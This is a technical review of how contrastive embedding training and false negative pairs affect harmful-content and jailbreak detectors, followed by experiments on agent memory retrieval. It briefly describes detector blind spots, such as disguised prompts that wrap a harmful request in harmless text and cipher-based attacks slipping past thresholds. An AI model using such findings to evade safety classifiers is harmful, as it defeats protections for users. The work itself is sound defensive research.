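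The mask does not stop different texts with the same label from being used as negatives. Google also leaves out same-tower negatives, a technique that treats the other anchors in a batch as negatives. If the anchors were toxic comments, this technique would push them directly away from each other. Lee and colleagues at Google report that it lowered performance on most tasks, which they attribute to possible false negatives, but they give no scores for the comparison.

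The masks in *QZhou-Embedding Technical Report* and *Compass-Embedding v4* compare class labels instead of texts, so they also cover differently worded examples of the same class. *Compass-Embedding v4* also treats texts generated from the same "expert persona" as one class. *Bagging-Based Model Merging for Robust General Text Embeddings* (2026) describes training that uses only hard negatives for classification and clustering, as NV-Embed's final stage does. *Learning from Failures* (2026), on a model for images and text, keeps the in-batch negatives but makes collisions rarer by merging HatefulMemes with three datasets that have more labels before forming batches.

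A label-based mask works only where the data has the relevant labels. In ordinary search data, two requests for help with the same crime share no class label, so they remain negatives for each other.

Neither Google report measures the mask's effect on toxic comments or any other task. *Gemini Embedding 2* (Shanbhogue, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps the same mask, and its ablations cover synthetic data, training stages and video data. The original Gemini model scored 88.75 on ToxicConversations, four points below NV-Embed. The gap is weak evidence about the mask's effect, because NVIDIA trained on that task's own data, while Google left out many of the benchmark's training sets.

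Google found that adding classification examples written by a language model raised the average score over four tasks from 57.6 to 75.2. Accuracy at telling positive from negative Amazon reviews rose from 67.3 to 96.5. These gains are several times the loss from in-batch negatives in NV-Embed. A developer would probably improve a weak detector more by adding examples of the distinction it misses than by cleaning up the negatives.

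### Pushing harmful texts apart on purpose

Training on safety labels gives a more direct test. Qiu and Li (2026), in *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*, started from all-mpnet-base-v2, the model that Truong and colleagues retrained on negation. They fine-tuned it on pairs of texts, treating two harmful or two harmless texts as a match and a mixed pair as a mismatch. The loss is

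$$L=\log\Big(1+\sum_{p}\sum_{n}\exp\big[\lambda(s_n-s_p)\big]\Big)$$

where *sₚ* is the similarity of a matching pair, *sₙ* that of a mismatched pair, and *λ* sets the scale. The loss is high when mismatched pairs are more similar than matching ones.

They then compared two detectors that use the same embeddings. One is logistic regression. The other groups the harmful and the harmless examples into four to 12 clusters each, stores the centre of each cluster as a *prototype*, and gives a new text the label of its nearest prototype.

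Fine-tuning raised the prototype detector's accuracy by 9 to 18 points on four benchmarks and the classifier's by 4 to 13. On WildGuardMix, a set of ordinary and adversarial prompts, the prototype detector's accuracy rose from about 79% to 94%. The original embeddings evidently did not group texts by harmfulness, and this reduced the prototype detector's accuracy more than the classifier's because the prototype detector relies on distance. These results do not show that contrastive training had damaged the embeddings, since all-mpnet-base-v2 was never trained to separate harmful text from harmless text.

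In the most relevant experiment, reported in an appendix, Qiu and Li continued training for up to five rounds after the fine-tuning. In each round they grouped the harmful texts into clusters and used harmful texts from different clusters as negatives for each other. These are false negative pairs for a detector, because it should classify both texts as harmful. The table gives accuracy, followed by ROC-AUC, the chance that a random harmful text gets a higher harm score than a random harmless one.

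| Benchmark and detector | Before | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix, prototypes | 94.1%, 0.986 | 91.2%, 0.961 |
| WildGuardMix, classifier | 94.4%, 0.987 | 92.8%, 0.979 |
| BeaverTailsQA, prototypes | 80.5%, 0.877 | 79.3%, 0.833 |
| BeaverTailsQA, classifier | 82.2%, 0.894 | 81.3%, 0.885 |
| TomGibbs, prototypes | 93.4%, 0.959 | 89.7%, 0.964 |
| TomGibbs, classifier | 92.4%, 0.980 | 95.3%, 0.958 |

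On WildGuardMix and on BeaverTailsQA, a set of questions with answers, both detectors got worse, and the prototype detector's ROC-AUC fell more. This would be expected if false negative pairs distort distances and a trained classifier can partly compensate. The embeddings also changed as expected. On WildGuardMix, a measure of separation rose from 0.22 to 0.89 between harmful clusters but fell from 0.91 to 0.47 between harmful and harmless texts.

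On TomGibbs, a smaller set of attacks that use word-substitution ciphers, accuracy and ROC-AUC moved in opposite directions for both detectors. In a separate test that replayed these conversations turn by turn, the extra rounds helped the prototype detector. The share of harmless conversations it flagged fell from 100% to 22%, and it missed 4% of the harmful ones afterwards. Part of this change may come from the detector's threshold, which rose from 0.25 to 0.60.

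The experiment used only one random seed. It also had no control run with the same amount of extra training but without the harmful-harmful negatives, so overfitting could explain some of the decline. Every harmful text had many such negatives in round after round of training, many more than a general embedding model would get from accidental collisions. Even so, the classifier's accuracy fell by less than two points on the two larger benchmarks.

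### Choosing negatives for implicit hate speech

Implicit hate speech conveys contempt for a group through insinuation, without slurs. Hateful and harmless posts about the same group often share most of their words, so the choice of negatives in contrastive training should matter a lot. Researchers in this area train the encoder and the classifier together, adding a contrastive loss to the ordinary classification loss.

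Kim, Jin and colleagues (2024) present a method called LAHN in *Label-aware Hard Negative Sampling Strategies with Momentum Contrastive Learning*. LAHN keeps a queue of up to 2,048 recent embeddings and discards those with the anchor's label. From the rest, it picks the 16 to 64 that are most similar to the anchor and that the model is most likely to misclassify. They scored it by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the hateful and harmless classes. The results below are for BERT, an older and smaller language model, trained on a set of tweets called IHC.

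| Training loss | IHC | SBIC | DynaHate | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification only | 77.5 | 57.1 | 53.7 | 60.8 |
| With contrast against the random batch | 77.8 | 59.2 | 55.8 | 62.2 |
| With LAHN's negatives | 78.4 | 62.8 | 57.8 | 63.2 |

LAHN gained less than a point on tweets like those in training and between two and six points on the three other datasets. An ablation with RoBERTa, a similar model, was meant to separate the effects of the method's parts. Using the whole queue as negatives gave 79.0 on IHC, choosing hard negatives with the opposite label gave 80.0, and adding the weighting by likely mistakes gave 80.6. The gain from 79.0 to 80.0 might come from removing false negative pairs, but the paper describes the whole-queue version inconsistently. In one place that version appears to use the labels, and in another it includes posts with the anchor's own label. The change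 also made the negatives harder, which is another possible cause of the gain.

Muhamad and Sari (2026), in *Aligning Implied Statements for Implicit Hate Speech Generalizability*, blame false negatives more directly. Their method, ImpSH, replaces the in-batch negatives with one post that has the opposite label and lies slightly farther from the anchor than the positive. The positive for a hateful post is a human annotator's statement of what the post implies. Muhamad and Sari also tested AugSH, which selects negatives the same way but makes its positives by swapping in synonyms, and ImpCon, an older method that uses the implied statements with ordinary in-batch negatives. They trained on IHC and averaged results over four random seeds. HateBERT is a version of BERT trained on abusive posts.

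| Method | BERT, tested on SBIC | BERT, tested on DynaHate | HateBERT, tested on SBIC | HateBERT, tested on DynaHate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification loss only | 56.9 | 53.3 | 58.8 | 54.8 |
| AugSH: synonyms, selected negative | 59.2 | 54.8 | 58.2 | 54.8 |
| ImpCon: implied statements, in-batch negatives | 60.8 | 57.9 | 63.9 | 59.5 |
| ImpSH: implied statements, selected negative | 61.4 | 59.2 | 65.0 | 60.8 |

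ImpSH beat ImpCon, which uses the same kind of positives but different negatives, by 0.6 to 1.3 points. It beat AugSH by 2.2 to 6.8 points, and there only the positives differed. The positives therefore mattered more than the negatives, as they did when Thakur and colleagues relabelled false negatives in search data. SharedCon, which pairs posts with the same label and similar meaning but keeps in-batch negatives, scored 65.2 with BERT on SBIC, well above ImpSH.

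A one-point difference is also hard to trust in this field. Both papers tested ImpCon with BERT trained on IHC and scored on SBIC, but Kim and colleagues report 54.6 and Muhamad and Sari report 60.8, a gap of 6.2 points.

### Which harmful texts get through

Accuracy, ROC-AUC and macro-F1 can all improve while a detector misses more harmful content, as happened in Qiu and Li's transfer tests. They adapted the encoder and both detectors to each of four benchmarks in turn, tested them on the other three without further training, and averaged the 12 results.

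| | Accuracy | Missed detections | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 70.3% | 16.7% | 47.3% |
| Prototypes | 71.9% | 26.1% | 32.6% |

Qiu and Li call the prototype detector more robust because its accuracy is higher, but it missed over 50% more harmful content than the classifier. The two detectors rank texts almost equally well, with an average ROC-AUC of 0.764 for the classifier and 0.769 for the prototypes. Most of the difference in misses therefore probably comes from the thresholds, which Qiu and Li chose on the original benchmark.

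Some detectors performed poorly on datasets they were not trained on. After training on BeaverTailsQA, the prototype detector missed 58% of the harmful prompts in WildJailbreak and the classifier missed 44%, while detectors trained on WildJailbreak missed about 5%. The change from question-answer pairs to adversarial prompts could explain this gap even if the contrastive training had no flaw. The tests did not include the original encoder, so it is unclear whether fine-tuning made transfer better or worse.

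For one variant of their classifier, Qiu and Li grouped the harmful texts into clusters and calculated how often an earlier version missed the texts in each cluster. They used the clusters with high miss rates to create extra inputs for the classifier, but did not report the rates or the subjects of the clusters, so their results don't show where the earlier version's blind spots were. On WildGuardMix, the extra inputs raised missed detections from 5.6% to 6.4%.

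A researcher could repeat this calculation for NV-Embed by training one classifier on each version's embeddings and finding the toxic comments that only the classifier for the version with in-batch negatives misses. If those comments do not come mainly from classes and wordings that collided in training, the weaker pull toward the label would be the better explanation.

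## Tests of finished harmful-content detectors

Most people who build detectors can't retrain the embedding model, so they add a classifier or a lookup to a frozen one and record which harmful texts get through. These tests take little compute and can uncover blind spots that don't show up in an average score. But they can't show which part of training caused a blind spot, because published embedding models usually differ in size, data, loss and negative examples all at once.

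### Similar prompts with opposite verdicts

In *Safe-Embed* (2024), Kim and colleagues tested 11 embedding models without building a detector. They first tested whether a model separates an unsafe prompt from a safe one that resembles it. They paired each of the 250 safe prompts in XSTest with an unsafe one, writing 50 of the unsafe prompts themselves. The table below shows the average similarity across the 11 models for five of the ten types of pair, corrected for each model's random-pair average. A lower score means better separation.

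| What separates the safe prompt from the unsafe one | Similarity |
|---|---|
| It asks for a historical fact, not a biased opinion | 0.64 |
| It has a safe setting, such as a video game | 0.59 |
| It has a harmless target | 0.49 |
| It uses a word with two meanings, such as "kill" | 0.42 |
| It uses a figure of speech | 0.36 |

The models handled double meanings fairly well but did worse when a small piece of context changed whether a text was harmful. For example, most of them placed a question about stealing a car in the game GTA 4 close to the same question with no mention of the game.

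These prompts could be too close together because training seldom contrasts such prompts, or because the network is too small to represent the difference. False negative pairs are a poor explanation, because they push texts apart. Kim and colleagues' other test of separation gives some support to the network-size explanation. They had GPT-4 turn each of 939 unsafe prompts into five safe ones with small edits, then measured the similarity between each unsafe prompt and its closest safe version. Across the four sizes of Sentence-T5, this similarity fell from 0.682 in the smallest model (110 million parameters) to 0.596 in the largest (4.9 billion).

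The edits weren't always small. For example, one unsafe prompt is about how to cause a person the most pain, and one of its safe versions is about how to help someone in pain feel better. A model can separate those two without having learned what makes a prompt unsafe.

### Unsafe prompts of the same kind

Kim and colleagues also measured whether unsafe prompts of one kind lie near each other, which is closer to what false negative pairs might damage. They sorted the 939 prompts into 12 types of harm and computed a score for each type *C*, which they call categorical purity:

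$$CP(C)=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{p\in C}\frac{n_C(p)}{10}$$

Here *n_C*(*p*) is the number of prompt *p*'s ten nearest neighbours that also belong to *C*. Requests for personal information and prompts that express stereotypes scored highest. Disinformation and hate speech scored lowest, which Kim and colleagues attribute to the breadth of those categories. Category size also affects the score, because a prompt in a large category has more neighbours from that category by chance.

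The most suggestive comparison is between two versions of SimCSE, an older embedding model. The unsupervised version uses the same sentence as both anchor and positive, with small random changes inside the network, so two different wordings of a request can only be paired as negatives. It had the lowest average purity of all 11 models. The supervised version, which uses pairs in which one sentence implies the other, had higher purity. One would expect this if false negative pairs scatter related prompts and varied positives pull them back together.

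But LLM2vec-Mistral, which applies the same unsupervised method to a seven-billion-parameter language model, scored about as well as the 335-million-parameter Sentence-T5, so a better starting model apparently makes up for much of the difference. The supervised SimCSE was worse than the unsupervised one at separating unsafe prompts from their safe versions (0.732 against 0.677), so supervised training seems to help with one task and hurt with the other.

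Neither measure counts missed detections. All 939 prompts in the purity test are unsafe, so a disinformation prompt whose neighbours are all hate speech would score zero for purity even though a lookup would still block it.

### Newer embedding models

No one seems to have published a repeat of *Safe-Embed* on current embedding models. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* runs newer safety systems on XSTest, but it covers language models that act as classifiers and OpenAI's moderation service, not classifiers on frozen embeddings. *Enforcing LLM Safety through DMD-based Classification of Prompt-Response Embedding Dynamics* (2026) uses a Qwen3 embedding model, but it examines whether a detector should classify a prompt and its response together, not how the model arranges similar prompts.

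The closest recent test, *A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction* (Kadadekar, 2026), compared how well four frozen models separate safe responses from unsafe ones. Two, MiniLM and mpnet, are contrastively trained embedding models. The other two are ordinary Qwen2.5 language models, whose internal states Kadadekar averaged to get one embedding per text. Each model supplied embeddings for two detectors. One scores a response by its similarity to the average embedding of safe responses, as an existing detector for language models with hidden triggers does. The other is logistic regression. The table gives ROC-AUC, where random guessing scores 0.5.

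| Data and detector | MiniLM | mpnet | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails, similarity to safe average | 0.533 | 0.509 | 0.545 | 0.529 |
| BeaverTails, logistic regression | 0.632 | 0.639 | 0.690 | 0.695 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, similarity to safe average | 0.491 | 0.457 | 0.501 | 0.481 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, logistic regression | 0.733 | 0.775 | 0.819 | 0.843 |
| Aegis, similarity to safe average | 0.358 | 0.389 | 0.381 | 0.405 |
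| Aegis, logistic regression | 0.818 | 0.856 | 0.843 | 0.857 |

Similarity to the safe average was nearly useless with all four models, including the two that had no contrastive training. The fault lies in the rule. If *μₛ* and *μᵤ* are the average embeddings of safe and unsafe responses, the expected difference between a safe response's score and an unsafe one's is

$$\frac{\|\mu_s\|^2-\mu_s\cdot\mu_u}{\|\mu_s\|}$$

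and nothing forces this to be positive. A safe and an unsafe answer to the same question share a topic, so the two averages point in almost the same direction (their cosine was between 0.825 and 0.999), and the unsafe average can extend farther along it. Scoring responses along the difference *μₛ* − *μᵤ* raised ROC-AUC to between 0.588 and 0.793 on the same embeddings. Somebody who tested only the first rule might have blamed the embedding model.

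Contrastive training looks worse in the rows for logistic regression, where both language models beat both embedding models on the two data sets with human labels. Contrastive training may have removed some information about safety, but the language models are also much larger. In addition, mpnet beat the smaller Qwen model on Aegis, whose labels come from a jury of language models. A fairer comparison would use one language model before and after contrastive training, such as Mistral 7B and NV-Embed, which was built from it.

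Kadadekar also found that topic can inflate a detector's score. On the full PKU-SafeRLHF data, a detector given only the prompts achieved a ROC-AUC of 0.741 to 0.831 at predicting whether the responses were safe. When each safe response was paired with an unsafe response to the same prompt, the ROC-AUC fell to exactly 0.5, which is chance level. A detector that mostly recognises dangerous topics will miss harmful answers to ordinary questions, and a test set without matched prompts won't reveal this problem.

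### One embedding model with seven classifiers

Ahmed and colleagues built Reflex-Guard on bge-small, an embedding model with 33 million parameters. Their collection has 30,568 prompts, of which 15,568 are harmful. They kept the embedding model fixed and compared seven classifiers. The best, a decision-tree ensemble, caught 95.9% of harmful prompts, while logistic regression caught 94.7% and a vote among the five nearest training prompts caught 86.0%.

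Replacing only the classifier, a nearest-prompt vote, cut missed detections from 14.0% to 4.1%. Part of that gap comes from the threshold, since the vote also raised fewer false alarms. The threshold doesn't explain all of it, because the vote also had a lower ROC-AUC (0.969 against 0.990).

The 95.9% probably comes from testing on a random sample from the same sources as the training data. That is an easier test than the separate test set the paper describes, which comes from sources not used in training. The share of a test set that is harmful can be calculated from a classifier's accuracy, precision and recall. For all seven classifiers it is about 51%, the same as in the whole collection, whereas 56% of the separate test set is harmful.

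Ahmed and colleagues also tested 60 disguised prompts, in which harmless-looking text surrounds the harmful request. Their mean harm score was 0.05, and the detector missed all of them at its default threshold of 0.25. Lowering the threshold to 0.03 caught all 60. According to the paper, this caused no false alarms among 2,000 harmless prompts, because none of those scored above 0.027.

If that is right, the embedding still distinguished the disguised prompts from harmless ones, and the blind spot came from the classifier and its threshold. But the published figures conflict. The paper reports that most of the disguised prompts scored between 0.019 and 0.023, too low to be detected at a threshold of 0.03. The detection rates at other thresholds imply scores between 0.03 and 0.07, which fits the mean of 0.05, so the lower range is probably a mistake. The claim about false alarms is harder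 to explain. A precision of 95.2% at the default threshold means that the detector blocked about 5% of harmless prompts, which is impossible if none scored above 0.027.

The harmless prompts were also ordinary questions and writing tasks. A better test of the lower threshold would include harmless requests presented in the same way as the disguised harmful ones.

### The same detector on unfamiliar prompts

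*Improved Large Language Model Jailbreak Detection via Pretrained Embeddings* (Galinkin and Sablotny, 2025), an NVIDIA study first released in 2024, reports a larger drop. Jailbreaks are prompts written to get around a language model's safety training. Galinkin and Sablotny combined four embedding models with several classifiers and trained them on about 17,000 prompts, 1,580 of them jailbreaks. They then tested two of the detectors, both random forests (another decision-tree method), on two public data sets. One detector uses a Snowflake embedding model, and the other uses an NVIDIA model derived from E5.

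| Test set | Snowflake: missed | Snowflake: false alarms | NVIDIA E5: missed | NVIDIA E5: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out part of their own data | 22% | 0.9% | 24% | 0.9% |
| ToxicChat | 81% | 0.2% | 30% | 4.6% |
| JailbreakHub | 4% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 14.3% |

The Snowflake detector's miss rate ranges from 4% to 81% with the same embeddings and classifier. JailbreakHub comes from the research team that supplied most of the training prompts, so many of its jailbreaks may also have been in the training data. ToxicChat, which contains real users' messages to a chatbot, is less similar to that data. The miss rates on ToxicChat are consistent with a test set of only 91 jailbreaks, of which the Snowflake detector would have missed 74 and the other detector 27. Galinkin and Sablotny also think slightly too many ToxicChat prompts are labelled as jailbreaks.

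The E5 detector raised about 19 times as many false alarms on ToxicChat as the Snowflake detector, so much of the difference between them may come from where each detector's threshold happened to fall. The difference therefore isn't good evidence that the Snowflake embeddings have a blind spot that the E5 embeddings lack. On their own data, the best classifiers for the four embedding models had F1 scores between 0.824 and 0.833, although the models, which included a 2020 search model and NV-Embed, were trained very differently. If training choices do create blind spots, these overall scores don't show them.

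AlDahoul and Zaki (2026), in *NYUAD at ArGuard Shared Tasks*, found a similar drop with Arabic prompts. During development, logistic regression on OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large caught 97% of unsafe prompts and passed 88% of safe ones. They report that it did much worse in the final test, where half the prompts were safe instead of a fifth. They replaced it with a lookup that blocks a prompt if its average cosine distance to the five nearest unsafe training prompts is below 0.45. The lookup classified 84.7% of prompts correctly.

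They attribute the drop to a shift in the data and stress the new balance between safe and unsafe prompts. The change in balance alone can't explain much of the drop, because the original classifier would have got about 92.5% right on an evenly split test if the prompts within each class had stayed the same. Either the wording or subjects of the prompts must also have changed, or the classifier had overfitted to the development data.

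### Noise added to embeddings

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, report a much larger failure. They trained logistic regression to recognise toxic comments from the internal states of Qwen language models, then added random noise to the test embeddings to simulate a model update. They describe the noise as changing an embedding's direction by about one degree. ROC-AUC fell from at least 0.85 to about 0.50.

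The formula in the paper gives a far larger change. It adds independent noise with a standard deviation *σ* of 0.02 to each of 896 coordinates of an embedding of length 1. The length of the noise is then about

$$\sigma\sqrt{d}=0.02\times\sqrt{896}\approx 0.60$$

where *d* is the number of coordinates. Random noise in so many dimensions is almost perpendicular to the embedding, so the angle is about arctan(0.60), or 31 degrees. A one-degree change would need a *σ* of about 0.0006. For comparison, two random prompts in the Sentence-T5 base model are only about 44 degrees apart on average.

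The results are less alarming when the noise is expressed as an angle. Sahoo and colleagues found that noise below 0.01 reduced ROC-AUC by less than 5%, and noise of 0.01 already corresponds to 17 degrees. Their signal-to-noise calculation also doesn't explain the collapse. They calculated a ratio of 2.79 at the point of failure, but under their assumptions that much noise would reverse only about 5% of the classifier's decisions.

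Another test by Sahoo and colleagues casts doubt on their code. It adds one fixed vector to every embedding, which changes every score from a linear classifier by the same amount, apart from a small effect of rescaling the embeddings to length 1. ROC-AUC depends only on how the scores rank the texts, so it should hardly change, yet they report a fall to near chance here too. In a third test, which rotates the embeddings, a setting of 0.02 does mean about two degrees. A collapse at that angle would be important if somebody reproduced it.

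The study also concludes that instruction tuning makes toxic and harmless text harder to separate. Its base model has 0.6 billion parameters and its instruction-tuned model has four billion, so the comparison can't distinguish the effect of tuning from the effect of size. Neither is a contrastively trained embedding model, so the study provides no evidence about contrastive training. Its advice to retrain and retest a classifier whenever the embedding model changes is still sensible.

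### How much one vector can hold

Compressing a whole text into one embedding might create blind spots however good the training is. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, prove a limit of this kind for search. Suppose that a collection has *n* documents and that for every possible set of *k* documents, some query should return exactly that set. If each right document must score at least 2*γ* above each wrong one, the number of dimensions *d* must satisfy

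$$d\ge\frac{\log\binom{n}{k}}{\log(1+1/\gamma)}$$

With a million documents, ten results and a *γ* of 0.1, this gives 52 dimensions. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands, so the limit by itself explains few failures. Weller and colleagues optimised the vectors directly, without a language model, and still needed several times as many dimensions as the limit. By extrapolation, they estimate that 1,024 dimensions could represent every pair among about four million documents.

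They then built a data set called LIMIT, which lists things that 50,000 invented people like. Each query asks who likes one thing and has two correct answers. Leading embedding models struggled to place even 20% of the correct people among their first 100 results, and training on similar examples barely helped. Keyword search was almost perfect.

*Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, a follow-up by Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026), suggests that lack of room in the embedding space is rarely the problem. They froze the document embeddings and searched directly for the best query vector for each question. On nearly all of 20 data sets, these vectors could retrieve at least 95% of the right documents, while the embedding models' own query vectors rarely reached 50%. A real query encoder might not be able to match the higher figure, because vectors fitted to known answers need not relate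 to the wording of the question. But the result does show that the right documents could be retrieved from the existing embeddings.

Their result on LIMIT suggests that a severe blind spot can persist even when fine-tuning has no false negative pairs. They fine-tuned Qwen3-Embedding-4B with InfoNCE, counting all the right answers to a query as positives. LIMIT's labels are complete by construction, so this training should have contained no false negative pairs. The model learned its training queries perfectly but retrieved only 6.8% of the right answers to new ones. A model that keeps a separate vector for each word or word fragment reached 99.8%.

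*The Voronoi Bottleneck* (2026) attributes a larger role to the number of dimensions. Its manual review of 500 failed product searches attributed 40.2% of the failures to having too few dimensions. That figure is hard to reconcile with the paper's finding that even the hardest queries needed only 256 of the model's 384 dimensions, and a person reading a failed search can't tell whether more dimensions would have fixed it.

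A detector may need to find only one harmful stored prompt near a message to block it, whereas LIMIT requires the exact set of matches. Compression is a more plausible cause of errors when a short harmful request sits inside a long harmless text, as in Reflex-Guard's disguised prompts.

### Separating the explanations

A blind spot in a finished detector has at least five possible causes besides false negative pairs. Each calls for its own comparison.

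| Possible cause | Comparison | Result that would point to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Weak classifier or threshold | Keep the embeddings and change the classifier | Misses fall without more false alarms |
| Unfamiliar inputs | Keep the embeddings and train the classifier on some prompts of the missed kind | It catches other prompts of that kind |
| Label noise | Have several people relabel the misses without knowing the detector's verdict | Many of the misses turn out to be harmless or disputed |
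| Little harmful text in the embedding model's training | Retrain it with more harmful text, and separately with a mask for false negatives | The added text helps and the mask doesn't |
| Compression into one vector | Train a single-vector and a multi-vector model on the same pairs | Only the single-vector model has the blind spot |

It makes sense to start with comparisons that keep the embeddings fixed, because they take little effort and the evidence so far suggests that the factors they test often matter. The choice of classifier changed Reflex-Guard's miss rate more than threefold. Unfamiliar prompts probably account for much of the Snowflake detector's failure on ToxicChat, though such failures aren't inevitable. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) trained safety classifiers on the internal states of a 27-billion-parameter language model and found that they transferred relatively well to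 three other data sets. Label noise is a particular concern for categories that people define differently. AlDahoul and Zaki call inconsistent labelling a main limitation of their work, and their seven-way classifier did worst on "harm to others", which overlaps with bullying and fraud.

Fixing a classifier doesn't always reveal why it failed. If it improves after training on the kind of prompt it missed, the embedding must have kept the information the classifier needed. But false negative pairs could still have pushed those prompts away from similar ones, and the new examples could have taught the classifier to compensate. A lookup is therefore a more sensitive test for this error. Researchers could store one wording of each harmful request and test whether the lookup finds the others, using two embedding models that differ only in the mask.

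The scarcity of harmful text is the hardest cause to separate from the effects of contrastive training. Both the study that added negated sentences and the detectors fine-tuned on safety labels showed that new contrasts can improve classification. But added texts also bring new positives and negatives, so the retrained model may improve for any of these reasons. A better test would train four models, with and without the extra harmful text and with and without the mask, and compare how many harmful texts each one misses at the same false-alarm rate.

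## Training experiments on agent memory retrieval

An agent sometimes needs a stored note that looks nothing like the user's current remark. In one test conversation, John takes salsa lessons for his cousin's wedding, and a month later he gets everyone dancing at the office party. A good assistant would connect the two. Qwen3-Embedding-4B, a general embedding model, ranks the salsa lessons 39th among about 600 stored turns, so a lookup that returns ten notes misses them. Shi trained the query side of this model on invented life stories, and the lessons then ranked first in all three training runs. Shi also varied the negatives, so these experiments are the most useful evidence so far on whether false negative pairs harm agent memory.

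### Learning from simulated lives

People rarely write down the link between two such statements, so ordinary training pairs seldom contain it. Shi had language models invent people instead. Each call produced one person with about ten early statements, each with three later remarks that should bring it to mind and one direct question about it. Shi instructed the models not to mention the earlier topic or hint at it in the later remarks. In one example, a pharmacist with type 2 diabetes mentions a strict low-carb diet and later asks for train snacks that won't cause an afternoon crash. The later remark is the anchor and the earlier statement is the positive.

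Shi built three sources of about 32,000 pairs each, for about three dollars in total. In the "facts" source, GPT-4.1-mini wrote personal facts followed by requests to an assistant. In the "chat" source, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash wrote a year of conversation with a friend, in which goals and plans succeed, fail or change. For the third source, DeepSeek wrote new pairs using the same prompt as the "facts" source.

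The system, called Madeleine, scores a stored memory *m* for a remark *q* by adding two similarities:

$$s(q,m)=\cos\big(E(q),E(m)\big)+\cos\big(E_\theta(q),E(m)\big)$$

*E* is the frozen original model, and *E_θ* is a copy with a small set of trainable weights. Only the remark passes through the copy, so the stored memories keep their old embeddings. To add Madeleine to an existing memory system that uses the same embedding model, a developer replaces the query embedding with *E*(*q*) + *E_θ*(*q*).

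Because the memories are frozen, the program embeds every training statement once and compares each remark with the whole collection, which holds 7,522 statements for the facts source. The negatives therefore don't depend on which examples share a batch. A mask drops any negative whose cosine similarity to the positive exceeds 0.9.

Shi tested the resulting model, Madeleine, on LoCoMo-Plus, a set of 401 questions, each paired with one statement hidden earlier in a long conversation. Recall@10, the share of questions for which the statement appears in the first ten results, rose from 71.1% with the original model to 83.1%. The share of missed statements fell from 33% to 20% for goals and from 37% to 24% for values. Recall also rose on InMind, a benchmark of indirect questions about personal facts. A language model answered 52.4% of the LoCoMo-Plus questions correctly when it read Madeleine's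 three best matches and the turns around them, compared with 39.7% when it read the original model's matches.

Changing only the query was enough to find most of these statements, so the stored embeddings must already have held the information needed to find them. But, as with the negation triples, the gain doesn't show what caused the original weakness.

The new term can also reduce accuracy on ordinary questions about past conversations. With the eight-billion-parameter version of the model, accuracy fell from 63.5% to 60.9% because the term sometimes favoured a related situation over the turn that literally answered the question. The four-billion-parameter version showed no such drop.

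### Mixing two sources

Shi tested different choices of negatives on the smallest version of the model (0.6 billion parameters). Both columns give Recall@10 in percent, the first for LoCoMo-Plus and the second for ordinary questions that name what to retrieve.

| Training data | Associated statements | Ordinary lookup |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 35.9 | 67.3 |
| Facts source | 59.4 | 60.8 |
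| Chat source | 57.6 | 67.3 |
| Both, with negatives from both | 50.1 | 65.3 |
| Both, with negatives from the anchor's own source | 63.6 | 64.0 |
| All three, with negatives from the anchor's own source | 60.6 | 66.2 |

Mixing the two sources doubled the training data but lowered recall by at least 7.5 points. Drawing each remark's negatives only from its own source raised recall by 13.5 points, or 54 of the 401 statements. The choice of test questions can't explain a gain that large. Luck in training is harder to rule out, because Shi reports no repeat runs for the small model and no mixed-negative run on the larger ones.

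Other design choices mattered about as much. When Shi trained both the memory side and the query side on the facts source alone, recall was also 50.1%, and ordinary lookup fell to 56.1%. Shi also trained an adapter modelled on EAR, another memory system, using the same data, loss and negatives. Even with the frozen similarity added to its score, the adapter led to 45.1% correct answers on LoCoMo-Plus, seven points lower than Madeleine.

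### False negatives or recognisable sources

Shi attributes the drop from mixing to false negative pairs. A statement in the chat source may describe the same aspect of life as a statement in the facts source, so treating the two as a negative pair penalises a correct association.

The geometry makes this plausible. Since the memories can't move, training can only move the remark's embedding. If nearly all the negative weight falls on one statement *mⱼ*, the embedding moves along *m₊* − *mⱼ*, where *m₊* is the positive. The part of that movement that points toward the positive is

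$$(m_+-m_j)\cdot m_+=1-\cos(m_+,m_j)$$

This is 0.7 for an unrelated negative with a similarity of 0.3 to the positive, but only 0.15 for a related one with a similarity of 0.85, which the mask would keep. False negatives would therefore weaken the association the model learns without reversing it. The mixed run fits this pattern, because its 50.1% is below the result for either source alone but well above the original 35.9%.

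However, each source already contains many related statements. The facts source covers hundreds of invented people, many of whom must share a diet or an illness. Some direct questions were as general as "What is my diet?", so everyone else's diet counted as a wrong answer. (Shi removed the ones that coincided with test questions.) Statements from the same source should also be more alike than statements from different sources. If so, for a remark from the facts source, adding the chat statements would lower the share of negatives that are false negatives, yet recall fell.

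The other explanation is that the model learned to recognise the source, a known shortcut when training batches mix sources. The two sources have different authors and settings, so the model could use this shortcut to reject half of the negatives. With frozen memories, it could only do this by shifting the remark's embedding toward statements in the style of the remark's own source. The test conversations come from neither source, so the shift would only add noise to the ranking. Restricting negatives to one source removes the incentive to learn the shortcut.

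The ordinary lookup scores hardly differ between the two mixed runs (65.3% and 64.0%), but this is inconclusive because the frozen similarity term protects direct matches from either kind of damage. The restriction also halves the number of negatives, from about 15,000 to 7,500. In theory this matters little, because the number of negatives does not change the mutual-information optimum.

A better control would keep the negatives from both sources and remove only the false ones. A language model could mark the statements from the other source that each remark ought to recall, and the researcher could then train three more versions:

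- one that drops the marked statements and keeps the rest;
- one that drops the same number of unmarked statements of similar difficulty;
- one that keeps every statement after a single language model has rewritten both sources in the same style.

If recall returned to about 64% only in the first version, false negatives would be the better explanation. If it recovered only in the third, style would be the better explanation. Partial recovery in both would suggest that each contributes.

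### Chosen negatives without in-batch ones

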